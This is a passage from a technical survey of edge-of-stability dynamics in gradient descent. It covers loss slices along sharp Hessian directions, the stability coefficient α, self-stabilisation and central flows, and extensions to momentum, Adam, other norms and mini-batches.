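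*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* comes closest to applying the test to a transformer. As the step size grew, a small transformer went from a period-2 orbit to irregular oscillation. At the edge of stability, several Hessian eigenvalues were 5% to 14% above 2/η, while the curvature along the step equaled 2/η. Litman proves that an exact return after two steps requires the average curvature along the step to be 2/η, so the measurement is consistent with a near-periodic oscillation. The measurement does not determine the sign of α, but it suggests that the assumption of a single unstable direction fails in this transformer. The top eigenvalues formed a cluster whose order changed at every step, which can make power iteration underestimate the sharpness.

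*Taming Curvature* (2026) calculates the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer at successive points in training and finds that the leading eigenvector usually turns by less than 0.1 radians from one point to the next, apart from a few spikes. One would expect such spikes if the two largest eigenvalues sometimes swap places. Even a turn of 0.1 radians can change f''' by about 0.3 times the mixed third derivative, so each slice through a transformer needs a newly computed eigenvector.

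Evidence on alignment at larger scale is also indirect. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) compares gradients with Hessian eigenvectors in a 120-million-parameter language model. For individual weight matrices, the main gradient directions covered the top Hessian directions well on one side of the matrix and partly on the other. This compares groups of directions within single blocks of parameters, whereas Chen and Bruna's argument requires the whole gradient to line up with one eigenvector of the full Hessian. Nobody seems to have repeated that full-Hessian measurement on a language model.

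### How much the evidence supports

The measurements agree with the theory but are a weak test of it, because all of them come from runs in which training remained stable. No one has published α for a run that diverged just above the threshold, and no trained network is known to fail either the slice test or the exact condition. If nearly every network passes because it multiplies weights together, a positive α will not help predict which runs stay stable.

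Drift towards flatter minima could also explain the stability. In the earlier example with flat directions, gradient descent stayed bounded and converged despite a negative coefficient, because the swings pushed it towards flatter minima. The networks of Chen and Bruna and of Gan also had room to drift. Their stability may have come from a positive coefficient, from falling sharpness or from both, and the published measurements cannot separate these. No one has compared the slice α with α_full on the same trained network, so it is unknown how often the two disagree in practice.

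### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would use minima where the two conditions disagree. At an isolated minimum with a positive definite Hessian, only three combinations of signs are possible, leaving aside values of exactly zero:

| Slice α | α_full | Prediction if a positive slice α were necessary | Prediction of the exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
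| positive | positive | stable oscillation possible | stable oscillation |
| negative | positive | no stable oscillation | stable oscillation |
| negative | negative | no stable oscillation | gradient descent leaves the neighbourhood |

A network with about 1,000 parameters would be small enough to calculate every eigenvalue and eigenvector directly in double precision, which would remove the doubts about power iteration and the pseudoinverse. Smooth activation functions would avoid kinks, and weight decay would give the flat directions a slight curvature, isolating the minimum and preventing indefinite drift. Newton's method could then locate the minimum far more precisely than ordinary training.

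Ordinary networks may supply examples for only the first row of the table. The experimenter could fill the other rows by increasing the number of outputs or by using units such as x + x³, which gave a negative α in the single-output case. These minima need not be typical of practice, because the purpose is to find out which condition predicts how gradient descent behaves.

From each minimum, gradient descent would start with a small displacement along v and a step size just above 2/λ₁ but below 2/λ₂. The excess over 2/λ₁ must be small enough that the other directions adjust faster than the swings along v grow. With a sharpness of 10 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, the slowest directions take about 50 steps to settle. A step size 0.1% above the threshold is small enough, because the swings then grow by only 0.2% per step. They would need a few thousand steps, or a matter of seconds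 for such a network, to grow from a hundredth of the orbit's width to nearly the full width.

The experiment should record whether gradient descent stays near the minimum and also measure the width of the oscillation. The formula predicts this width from α_full with no free parameters, and doubling the excess step size should increase it by a factor of about 1.41. Repeating the experiment from larger displacements would show how far from the minimum the prediction holds.

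A transformer would be the natural next network to test, and computation is no longer a serious obstacle. Kiselev and Grabovoy computed leading eigenvectors for a small transformer language model in single precision, using a version of attention chosen for numerical stability. *Taming Curvature* reports that starting power iteration from the previous eigenvector gives better estimates than a random start, even with five Hessian-vector products. The harder problem is that the top eigenvalues are clustered. If several directions are unstable at once, the experimenter would have to compute α for many directions in the space they span, and neither the slice test nor the exact condition covers that case.

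## How researchers interpret slices along sharp directions

A slice along v shows how high the loss rises on either side of a minimum. Researchers disagree about how far that shape explains stable training above the threshold. Some explanations rely on the shape of the valley's walls, which is visible in a slice, while others rely on how the valley changes as the network moves along its floor, which a single slice can't show. Many researchers have also interpreted a narrow slice as a sign of poor performance on new data, but this interpretation has the weakest support.

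### Subquadratic growth

In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained three image networks, VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, by gradient descent until the loss had almost stopped falling. They picked a point on each training path and plotted the loss along the gradient there. The loss was convex near the bottom but rose more slowly than a parabola, which they call subquadratic growth. These slices match slices along the leading Hessian eigenvector only to the extent that the gradient aligns with it.

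When the loss grows subquadratically, its curvature falls with distance from the minimum until the swings stop growing, as on the quartic f₋. In a symmetric valley, gradient descent alternates between x and −x when ηf'(x) = 2x. Ma and colleagues prove that if the curvature falls strictly with distance and approaches zero, gradient descent converges to this orbit from almost every starting point, at any step size above the threshold. This result is much more general than the one for a positive α, which covers only small swings and step sizes just above the threshold, but it requires the whole function to have the right shape.

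One of their examples is f(x) = (1 + |x|) ln(1 + |x|) − |x|, whose curvature is 1/(1 + |x|) and whose threshold is η = 2. They started gradient descent at −5 with a step size of 5, then cut the step size to 3 and later to 1. The orbit equation gives oscillations between about ±4.05 at step size 5 and ±1.14 at step size 3, and gradient descent converges at step size 1. The slice test doesn't apply here, because the third derivative jumps from 1 to −1 at the minimum and so α doesn't exist. The size of the orbit also grows in proportion to the amount by which η exceeds 2, from 0.102 at η = 2.1 to 0.206 at η = 2.2, whereas the formula based on α would predict growth with the square root of that amount.

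Ma and colleagues suggest that uneven training data can cause subquadratic growth. In their smallest model, a network with one weight w has the loss x²w² on an input x, up to a maximum of 1. Large inputs produce narrow, steep wells and small inputs produce wide, shallow ones, so moving w away from zero takes one example after another out of its well. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and C, the average loss is

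C²w²/3 for |w| ≤ 1/C, and 1 − 2/(3C|w|) beyond

This loss is exactly parabolic near the minimum, so α is zero. Gradient descent remains bounded at every step size, but it doesn't settle into a period-2 orbit just above the threshold. With C = 3, the threshold is η = 1/3, and the runs at larger step sizes were chaotic. A cause had been proposed for subquadratic growth, but two years later Lowell and Kastner wrote that the cause was still unknown.

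Over longer distances, the plots showed a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. Ma and colleagues call this a structure of separate scales and use it to explain why the timing of a step-size cut matters. In a two-parameter model with a wide valley and a narrow one, they cut the step size from 2.5 to 0.25 after 650, 700 or 750 steps. The loss was similar at all three moments, but the time to converge afterwards differed greatly. The large step size moved the parameters along the wide valley towards the narrow one, and after an early cut they covered the remaining distance slowly.

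To extend the orbit theorem to many parameters, they assume that the loss is a sum of one-variable functions along perpendicular directions:

f(θ) = f₁(p₁·θ) + f₂(p₂·θ) + … + f_d(p_d·θ)

Each direction above its own threshold then oscillates independently of the others. Chen and Bruna object that matrix factorisation doesn't behave this way, because their runs diverged when a second component violated the coupling bound. The algebra shows why. For a 2 × 2 matrix X with rows r₁ and r₂,

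¼|XXᵀ − I|² = ¼(|r₁|² − 1)² + ¼(|r₂|² − 1)² + ½(r₁·r₂)²

The first two terms are independent double wells in the lengths of the rows, but the last term couples the rows. A slice that starts at X = I and changes only the length of r₁ keeps r₁·r₂ at zero, so it is a perfect double well and doesn't show the coupling.

This objection weakens the case for the separable model but does not affect the one-variable theorem. The same caution applies to slices along several eigenvectors. Ghosh and colleagues find that in deep linear networks the slice condition holds along every Hessian eigenvector, even though gradient descent oscillates along only some of them.

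### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain stability by a fall in the sharpness itself. Write S(θ) for the sharpness at θ. Its gradient ∇S, which points towards sharper regions, equals D³L[v, v, ·], the third derivative of the loss taken twice along v. Expanding the gradient of the loss at a displacement x along v gives

∇L(θ + xv) = ∇L(θ) + xSv + ½x²∇S + …

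The second term changes sign when the parameters cross the valley, which produces the oscillation. The third depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides and doesn't cancel. Each step therefore also moves the parameters by −½ηx²∇S, which is a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness.

During training, the ordinary gradient usually pushes the sharpness up. Let κ = −∇L·∇S measure that push, let μ = |∇S|², and let y be the excess of the sharpness over 2/η. Under simplifying assumptions, Damian and colleagues obtain two update rules:

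x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(κ − ½μx²)

The swings grow while y is positive. Once x² exceeds 2κ/μ, the swings reduce the sharpness faster than the gradient raises it, which produces the cycle seen in the Vision Transformer run. With κ = 0.5 and μ = 100, the sharpness starts to fall when the swing exceeds 0.1. In a continuous-time version of these rules, the cycle repeats without damping, like predator–prey cycles in ecology, and a smaller initial swing leads to a larger cycle.

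On average, gradient descent roughly follows the path of a method that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove this under conditions that include a continuing push towards higher sharpness and only one eigenvalue near the threshold. Their predictions of the loss and sharpness also matched training runs on standard networks.

A fixed straight slice can't show this mechanism, because the slice's third derivative is only the component of ∇S along v. The lasting fall in sharpness comes from the other components. In their short derivation, Damian and colleagues assume that ∇S is perpendicular to v, so that f''' = 0 and the whole effect takes place off the slice. A two-parameter loss makes this concrete:

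L(x, y) = ½yx² − κy

Here y is the sharpness. At any point on the valley floor (x = 0), the slice along x is an exact parabola. From that slice alone, one would predict that gradient descent diverges when y is above the threshold. But any swing wider than √(2κ) lowers y, which widens the parabola. A series of slices taken during training would show this widening.

The slice's own third derivative still matters, because the term in x³ that Berthier adds to this loss is what damps the cycles.

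Chen and Bruna raise a different objection, that the stable set containing the constrained path can be very small or empty. This set consists of the points with sharpness at most 2/η and no slope along v. For the two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)² with positive weights, it is empty when η exceeds 1. At η = 0.95 it is a short arc of minima from about (0.85, 1.18) to (1.18, 0.85). In a run at that step size, the nearest point of the arc didn't change during the first few steps, although the weights were moving quickly towards flatter regions. Chen and Bruna propose constraining only the second-largest eigenvalue, so that the set also includes minima that are too sharp along v.

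The objection limits where the theory applies but doesn't refute it. Self-stabilisation needs a flatter region to move into, and the repeated drops in sharpness during training suggest that there usually is one. When even the flattest minima are too sharp, as in the teacher–student run at η = 2.6, something else must keep the swings bounded.

### How the third and fourth derivatives trade off

Period doubling provides that explanation, and it combines the effects of the third and fourth derivatives. Suppose gradient descent on a slice alternates between m − a and m + a. The difference between the slopes at these points, divided by the distance 2a, is the average curvature over the swing, and on a period-2 orbit it must equal 2/η. For small swings,

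average curvature ≈ f'' − (f''')²a²/(2f'') + f''''a²/6 = f'' − αa²/(6f'')

The term with f''' is never positive, because the centre of the oscillation shifts towards the flatter side of the valley. The term with f'''' is negative when the valley flattens on both sides, as in subquadratic growth, and positive when it steepens on both sides.

On the double well ¼(x² − 1)², the shift of the centre lowers the average curvature by 9a², while the fourth derivative raises it by a². With a = 0.05, the average falls from 2 to 1.98, which is 2/η at η = 1.01. With the other derivatives unchanged, α would stay positive at this minimum for any fourth derivative below 54, and the actual value is 6. Doubling the third derivative would quadruple that limit.

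The shift of the centre is self-stabilisation confined to a line, since in both cases the oscillation pushes the parameters towards lower curvature. Along v, the slope of the loss soon stops this movement. Along a weakly curved eigenvector, the parameters move further before they settle, which produces the extra terms in the exact condition. Along a flat direction, the parameters drift because the loss has no slope to stop them.

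The two explanations still make different predictions. A positive α means that small swings can stay bounded even if the minimum can't become any flatter, whereas self-stabilisation requires the sharpness to fall. Period doubling is an exact description only near a minimum, and networks spend much of training on a valley floor that still slopes. Cohen and colleagues also point out in their work on central flows that several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together. When k eigenvalues do, the dynamics involve on the order of k² interacting quantities and are often chaotic, so a single orbit describes them poorly.

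### Following the average path

A central flow avoids these details by describing only the smoothed path. Cohen and colleagues average the expanded gradient over many swings, which removes the term that changes sign and leaves

∇L + ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the mean squared displacement along v. They then choose σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η, which gives σ² = 2κ/μ, the same value as the turning point in the self-stabilisation rules. The result is gradient descent with the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness removed. For a Vision Transformer, the predicted σ² closely followed the smoothed measurements. The flow also stayed near the real path through parameter space, while the path for infinitely small steps moved steadily away from it.

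In this theory, when the sharpness is 2/η, the loss on the slice at a distance σ from the bottom is about σ²/η above its lowest value. The training loss exceeds the loss on the central flow by this amount on average. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, the difference is 0.01. The loss on the central flow is the better measure of progress because it falls steadily even when the training loss goes up.

The central flow doesn't explain why the sharpness stops at 2/η, because Cohen and colleagues use that observation to calculate σ². Their derivation is informal. Berthier derives the same flow for a loss with a sharp valley, but also has to assume that the sharpness along the limiting path never exceeds 2/η. This assumption can fail in artificial examples such as the loss ½yx² − κy, where a run that starts with x exactly zero never oscillates, so nothing stops the sharpness from rising.

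Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, replaces the imposed limit with an equation for the size of the swings. The model follows the centre of the oscillation, its direction u and its half-width x. The centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, u turns towards the leading eigenvector, and the half-width obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The sharpness then settles near 2/η without any constraint. The model also reproduces how the sharpness overshoots and goes through damped oscillations when a network first reaches the threshold. A basic simulation needs two gradients and one Hessian-vector product per step, about three times the computation of gradient descent.

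Edge Flow gives the same prediction for f₊ and f₋, the two quartics with opposite signs of α. By symmetry, the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation cancel, so the centre stays at the minimum, where S = 1. At η = 2.1, x grows without limit in the Edge Flow equation for both functions, although gradient descent on f₋ settles at 0.218. The model includes the fall in sharpness along the valley but leaves out the shape of the walls. This may matter little in ordinary training, where the valley can become flatter, but it means that agreement between Edge Flow and a training run is not evidence about α.

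Berthier compares the central flow with three such models, which average over only the back-and-forth jumps. They reproduce the cycles in sharpness, but often with the wrong size or timing, so they improve overall accuracy only slightly.

### The two-step account

Litman starts from pairs of successive iterates. For any two points x and y in parameter space, define

A(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − |x − y|²/(2η)

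Setting the gradient of A with respect to x to zero gives the gradient descent step from x to y. The gradients with respect to x and y are both zero only at fixed points of gradient descent and at period-2 orbits. Near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, Litman solves for the centre of the orbit and obtains a function of the orbit's half-width alone. The fourth-order coefficient of this function along v is proportional to −α_full, so a positive α_full again means that orbits appear above the threshold.

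The method also covers tied leading eigenvalues, which Mulayoff and Stich's theorem excludes. When these eigenvalues are tied, small orbits can form only along directions where the fourth-order coefficient is stationary, meaning that a slight turn within the tied eigenspace doesn't change it to first order. This narrows the choice of slices to examine, but the method establishes only that orbits exist, and they may not attract nearby iterates.

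The same approach gives an exact formula for the change in loss over one step d:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) = −(|d|²/2η)(2 − ηr)

r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step, with the most weight at the start. The loss falls if and only if r is below 2/η. On f₋ at η = 2.1, the curvature is 1 at the minimum and 0.857 at the ends of the orbit. r is 0.952, which equals 2/η, so the loss is the same at both ends.

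Litman criticises accounts such as self-stabilisation for explaining how the sharpness is regulated near 2/η but not why training reaches that value from an arbitrary start. Litman tries to explain this by summing the formula over a whole run and using the argument about the total decrease in loss described at the beginning. This argument doesn't predict how long training stays near the threshold or how quickly the loss falls there.

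It also doesn't explain why a run stays bounded. Litman shows that steps lengthen as long as the average curvature along them exceeds 2/η, and concludes that a bounded run can't stay above that threshold. On f₊ the steps do lengthen, and gradient descent diverges. Litman therefore has to assume that the run is bounded, which a positive α or falling sharpness might explain.

### A narrow slice and test error

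The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997). Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues renewed interest in it with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017), which linked the weaker test results of large-batch training to sharper minima. The usual intuition is that the loss on new data has nearly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. If it shifts by s along v, the loss at the trained parameters rises by about ½λ_max s². A shift of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 when λ_max is 100, but by only about 0.005 when λ_max is 1.

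This comparison assumes that both valleys shift by the same distance. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed why this assumption can fail. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next layer by the same number doesn't change any output. The test error therefore stays the same, but this rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

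The two-weight network showed the same effect at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which compute the same function but differ about fiftyfold in sharpness. The stability quantity α is 48 at the first point and 0.96 at the second. Therefore, neither sharpness nor α can determine test error by itself, although each slice gives the correct step-size threshold for its minimum.

Despite the rescaling objection, sharpness and test accuracy could still be statistically linked among the minima that training finds, because gradient descent doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily and, with large steps, tends to balance them. But such a link would be hard to interpret, because the step size affects both the final sharpness and the path taken to reach it. Ma and colleagues trained two networks from the same starting point and cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01, at epoch 250 in one run and at epoch 500 in the other. The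 later cut gave better test accuracy, although accuracy had almost levelled off before either cut. Even if the final networks differed in sharpness, that would not show that sharpness caused the difference in accuracy.

Recent work on the edge of stability makes only limited claims about generalisation. Chen and Bruna wrote that flatness may help, citing common arguments in the field. By 2026, Kalra and colleagues described the evidence as mixed. Marion argues that the stability of the final minimum can't explain how large steps influence the solution during training. Litman derives a bound on how far two training runs can separate, but leaves its connection to generalisation for future work.

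A slice along v at a minimum gives the stability threshold for the step size, and a positive α indicates that small oscillations can stay bounded at step sizes just above it. Both values can quickly go out of date during training as the sharpness changes.

A slice of the training loss does not measure test error, because it is computed only from training data. Researchers can also plot the test loss along the same line, but only the value at t = 0 is the trained network's test loss. The other values are for networks with different parameters.

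## Mini-batches, momentum and adaptive optimisers

Most large networks are trained with momentum, a separate step size for each parameter, and gradients from random batches. Each one changes the stability threshold, the direction to slice, or both. Momentum requires the smallest change to the test.

### Momentum

Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

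Gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum is stable on a quadratic while λ_max < 2(1 + β)/η. With β = 0.9 the limit is 3.8/η, compared with 2/η without momentum. Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead, has the lower limit 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 1.36/η. Some optimisers multiply each new gradient by 1 − β first, which raises the heavy-ball limit to 38/η, so it is important to check which convention the code uses.

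Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, derive these limits from a single equation. They treat the optimiser as a filter that adds up past gradients with fixed weights Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and define Q(z) = Q₀ + Q₁/z + Q₂/z² + …. The displacement along an eigenvector then dies out if every solution z of

z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0

has absolute value below 1. For both kinds of momentum, the first solution to reach absolute value 1 does so at z = −1, which is the start of a period-2 oscillation. The threshold is therefore λ_max = 2/(ηQ(−1)). In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee trained with ten such filters on batches of 4,096 images, and at large step sizes the sharpness followed each filter's own threshold. For some filters the first solution reaches the limit elsewhere on the unit circle. The oscillation then has a different period, and α doesn't describe it.

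For heavy-ball momentum, α itself needs no change. On an orbit that alternates between θ₊ and θ₋, the update rule gives

θ₋ = θ₊ − (η/(1 + β)) ∇L(θ₊)

This is a plain gradient descent step with step size η/(1 + β), so the two methods have the same period-2 orbits at correspondingly scaled step sizes. The formula for the Lyapunov coefficient that Mulayoff and Stich use holds for any map. Applied to heavy-ball momentum, it gives

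C₀ = ((1 + β)/(1 − β)) · α_full/(3λ₁²)

The sign of α_full therefore still determines whether the orbit is stable just above the threshold, and a positive slice α is still sufficient.

Momentum narrows the range of step sizes over which the orbit is stable. On the double well with β = 0.9, the orbit appears at η = 1.9. At 1% above that step size, it alternates between 0.947 and 1.046, the same values as under plain gradient descent at 1% above its own threshold. If m is the orbit's multiplier under plain gradient descent, the orbit attracts nearby iterates under momentum only while m is between −((1 − β)/(1 + β))² and 1. For β = 0.9 the lower limit is about −0.003, compared with −1 for plain gradient descent, so the orbit becomes unstable 12% above the threshold instead of 24%.

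### Preconditioning

A preconditioned method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a positive definite matrix P, which is usually diagonal:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηP⁻¹∇L(θₜ)

While P is fixed, this is ordinary gradient descent in the coordinates P^(1/2)θ. The relevant matrix is the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), and its largest eigenvalue must stay below 2/η. If w is its leading eigenvector, the slice in the original parameters is

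f(t) = L(θ* + t P^(−1/2)w)

All the earlier results about α apply to this slice, but its direction can be very different from v. For example, if H has eigenvalues 100 and 1 along the two axes, and P has entries 50 and 0.1, the preconditioned curvatures are 2 and 10. The instability then begins along the second axis, at η = 0.2, and the slice along v would not show it.

### Adam

Adam combines momentum with a preconditioner that changes during training. It keeps a running average of the gradient, with decay rate β₁, and a running average of each squared gradient entry, with decay rate β₂. The diagonal entries of P are the square roots of the averaged squares plus a small constant ε. With P held fixed, the limit on the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian is

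2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η for the usual β₁ = 0.9. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that this eigenvalue typically settled at the limit in full-batch training, while the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that these two effects may explain why Adam tolerates a wide range of settings.

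A slice with P frozen describes Adam only over short stretches. With β₂ = 0.999, P adjusts over roughly 1,000 steps, and this adjustment alone can stabilise an oscillation. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, describe how growing swings increase the gradients and therefore the entries of P, which shortens the steps until the swings shrink and the steps lengthen again. They prove that Adam has a period-2 orbit even on a quadratic, where α is zero. With one parameter and negligible ε, the orbit lies at a distance of η(1 − β₁)/(2(1 + β₁)) from the minimum, whatever the curvature.

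The feedback can also stabilise an oscillation at a minimum with negative α. Take RMSProp, which is Adam with β₁ = 0, on a symmetric slice with negligible ε. Its orbit lies at a distance of η/2 from the minimum, and a linear calculation shows that for small η it attracts nearby iterates if

η² f''''/(12 f'') < (1 − β₂)/(2β₂)

This holds on f₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴, where α = −6, for step sizes up to about 0.032 when β₂ = 0.999. The fourth derivative still affects the outcome, but its sign alone no longer determines it.

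The leading eigenvector of the preconditioned Hessian may also be a direction in which Adam barely moves, because a direction with almost no gradient has small entries in P, which makes its preconditioned curvature large. Fong and Yang therefore measure curvature along the preconditioned gradient. In their full-batch runs, this active curvature stayed near the threshold even when the largest eigenvalue was well above it, most noticeably for small β₁. They also found long stretches in which successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, including in GPT-2 medium trained on 64 fixed text sequences. Their proofs with momentum cover only quadratic losses.

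Lee and Lee found similar gaps when they trained a five-layer tanh network with many full-batch optimisers. The measured sharpness ranged from 0.79 to 21.07 times the predicted threshold, with the highest value for AdaGrad, another adaptive method. Even plain gradient descent reached 1.62. When they measured curvature along the actual update u instead, the ratio for that AdaGrad run fell to 1.002. But this second ratio equals

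1 + ΔL/(η ∇L·u)

where ΔL is the change in the loss over the step. It is close to 1 whenever the loss changes much less than its slope predicts, as in any steady oscillation. The ratio takes about 5 milliseconds to compute, against 110 for an eigenvalue estimate, but it can't replace α, because it doesn't predict whether larger swings would grow.

### Steps measured in other norms

Other optimisers measure the length of a step differently. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, define a version of gradient descent for any norm ‖·‖, a rule for measuring length. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step. The spectral norm leads to the type of step used in Muon. For each norm they define a generalised sharpness,

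S = max dᵀHd over all d with ‖d‖ = 1

with the threshold S = 2/η. For the two-weight loss at (1, 1), the step-size threshold of ordinary gradient descent was 1. With the largest-entry norm, d = (1, 1) has length 1, so S is the sum of the Hessian's four entries, which is 4, and the threshold is 0.5. Block descent, which updates only the layer with the largest gradient, has S = 1 and a threshold of 2. The sharpest single layer, which was misleading for ordinary gradient descent, therefore gives the right answer for this method at a minimum.

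In their experiments on image networks and small transformers, S rose to 2/η and stayed near or slightly above it. In a spectral-norm run on CIFAR-10, the ordinary sharpness stayed far below 2/η. S is hard to compute exactly for some norms, so they estimated it with an iterative search from several random starts. With the largest-entry norm, too few starts underestimated S.

The theory for non-Euclidean gradient descent is much weaker than for ordinary gradient descent. On a quadratic, Islamov and colleagues prove convergence from every start when η is below 2/S, but above 2/S they prove divergence only for starts on the line through the maximising direction d. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary gradient descent, which diverges from almost every start when η is too large. A slice along d is the natural counterpart of the slice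 along v. But on a loss that isn't quadratic, the iterates may leave the line, and these theorems don't connect α on the slice with stability.

Muon and sign descent, which moves each parameter by a fixed amount, also take steps whose length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. The threshold for S is then proportional to the gradient's size and falls to zero at a minimum. With a fixed step size, these methods can't settle at any minimum with positive curvature, however flat, so comparing λ_max with 2/η doesn't show whether a minimum is stable.

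### One unstable batch

With mini-batches, each step uses the gradient of a different loss. Mulayoff and Stich study minima where the network fits every example perfectly, so that all the batch losses share the same minimum. The usual linear analysis replaces each loss by a quadratic. For one parameter and batches of one example, a step on example i multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by (1 − ηhᵢ)², where hᵢ is that example's curvature. The mean squared distance stays bounded if these factors average at most 1, which gives

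η ≤ 2(h₁ + … + hₙ)/(h₁² + … + hₙ²)

Their counterexample has two losses, f₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴ and fₐ(x) = ½ax² with a between 0 and 1, and each step uses one of them, chosen at random. For a = 0.5, the linear limit on the step size is 2 × 1.5/1.25 = 2.4. Yet they prove that at any step size above 2, the expected distance from the minimum grows without limit from every starting point except the minimum.

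The proof uses the case where f₊ is drawn at all of the first t steps, which has probability ½ᵗ. The expected distance is therefore at least ½ᵗ times the distance that gradient descent on f₊ reaches in t steps. Above η = 2, gradient descent on f₊ diverges faster than exponentially, so this lower bound grows without limit.

A typical run converges. At η = 2.1, a step on fₐ multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.05, while a step on f₊ near the minimum multiplies it by about 1.1. With equal numbers of each, the distance shrinks on average to about 0.23 of its previous value per step. A run that starts at a distance of 0.1 escapes only if its first twelve or so steps are all on f₊. This happens in about one in 4,000 runs, and some of those still recover. A run that starts at 0.01 would need about 36 such steps in a row, which would happen about once in 70 billion runs.

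Different definitions of stability therefore give very different limits for this pair:

| Requirement, with a = 0.5 | Largest step size |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent is stable on each loss separately | 2 |
| The average step lowers the loss it was computed on | 2.22 |
| The mean squared distance stays bounded in the linear analysis | 2.4 |
| Full-batch gradient descent is stable | 2.67 |
| A typical run converges from close to the minimum | 3 |

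Mulayoff and Stich mention earlier theory that also predicted convergence with high probability above the full-batch limit, but say experiments have not shown this convergence.

### The two mini-batch theorems

Both of their general theorems assume that each example's loss equals its Taylor series near the minimum and has zero gradient and a positive definite Hessian at the minimum. Every step draws a batch of B distinct examples, independently of earlier steps.

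Theorem 5 gives a necessary condition for stability. Mini-batch training diverges in expectation if gradient descent on one fixed batch, from the same start, diverges faster than exponentially, meaning that the t-th root of its distance from the minimum goes to infinity. Theorem 6 gives a sufficient condition. If η is below 2/λ_max(H_B) for the Hessian H_B of every possible batch, and training starts close enough to the minimum, the expected value of every even power of the distance goes to zero.

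The slice test is relevant to the gap between the two theorems. If a batch fails the exact condition for stable oscillation, faster-than-exponential divergence may begin at that batch's threshold, as it does on f₊. If every batch passes, training on some of the batches alone may oscillate stably above their thresholds, but neither theorem covers training that switches between batches.

These assumptions are hard for neural networks to meet. With squared loss and a perfect fit, the Hessian of one example's loss has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the network has outputs, so it can't be positive definite if the network has more parameters than outputs. A penalty on the weights would fix this, but the examples would then generally no longer share a minimum. Theorem 5 also doesn't apply to any loss with bounded curvature, because gradient descent on such a loss can't diverge faster than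 exponentially.

### Batch sharpness

Experiments on real networks point to an average over batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[|g_B|²]

where g_B is the gradient on batch B and E is the average over batches. This is the curvature of each batch's loss along its own gradient, with more weight on larger gradients. For the pair above it is 0.9 near the minimum, which gives the limit of 2.22.

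The experiments used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet, all trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. At every batch size, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while λ_max levelled off below that, at lower values for smaller batches. Then raising the step size or reducing the batch size made the loss jump before batch sharpness settled at 2/η again. The loss jumped even when λ_max was below both the old and new values of 2/η, so λ_max can't have been the limiting quantity. The experiments covered only image classification, without momentum or Adam.

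Back-and-forth movement is not enough to show that a mini-batch run has reached this regime. On a quadratic with gradient noise of variance C along v, the swings have variance

ηC/(λ(2 − ηλ))

even far below the threshold. The noise also tends to be strongest in the sharp directions. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that within fully connected layers, its variance grew roughly as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. Andreyev and Beneventano separate the two causes by changing the step size. Swings caused by noise grow a little and settle at a new width, whereas swings caused by curvature make the loss jump.

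### Choosing the slice

| Optimiser | Direction to slice | Threshold | What α establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-ball momentum | v | λ_max = 2(1 + β)/η | Same as for gradient descent, over a narrower range |
| Fixed preconditioner P | P^(−1/2)w | preconditioned sharpness = 2/η | Same as for gradient descent |
| Adam | P^(−1/2)w, with the current P | preconditioned sharpness = 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | Short-term behaviour only |
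| Descent in another norm | the maximising d | S = 2/η | Unproved |
| Mini-batches without momentum | leading eigenvector of each batch's Hessian | λ_max(H_B) = 2/η for each batch | Whether that batch alone can oscillate stably |

For Adam, it makes sense to check first that the gradient has a sizeable component along the chosen direction. If it doesn't, a slice along the recent updates better describes how Adam moves, although the theorems about α don't apply to that slice.

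With mini-batches, a slice of the full loss can easily give false reassurance, because training may already be at its stability limit when λ_max is well below 2/η. Checking every batch is impossible, but λ_max(H_B) can't exceed the average of the B largest single-example sharpnesses, so a step size below 2 divided by that average meets Theorem 6's step-size condition for every batch. This limit may be much lower than necessary. If the step size is above it, slices of the loss on the sharpest batches show which of them could make training diverge if drawn repeatedly.
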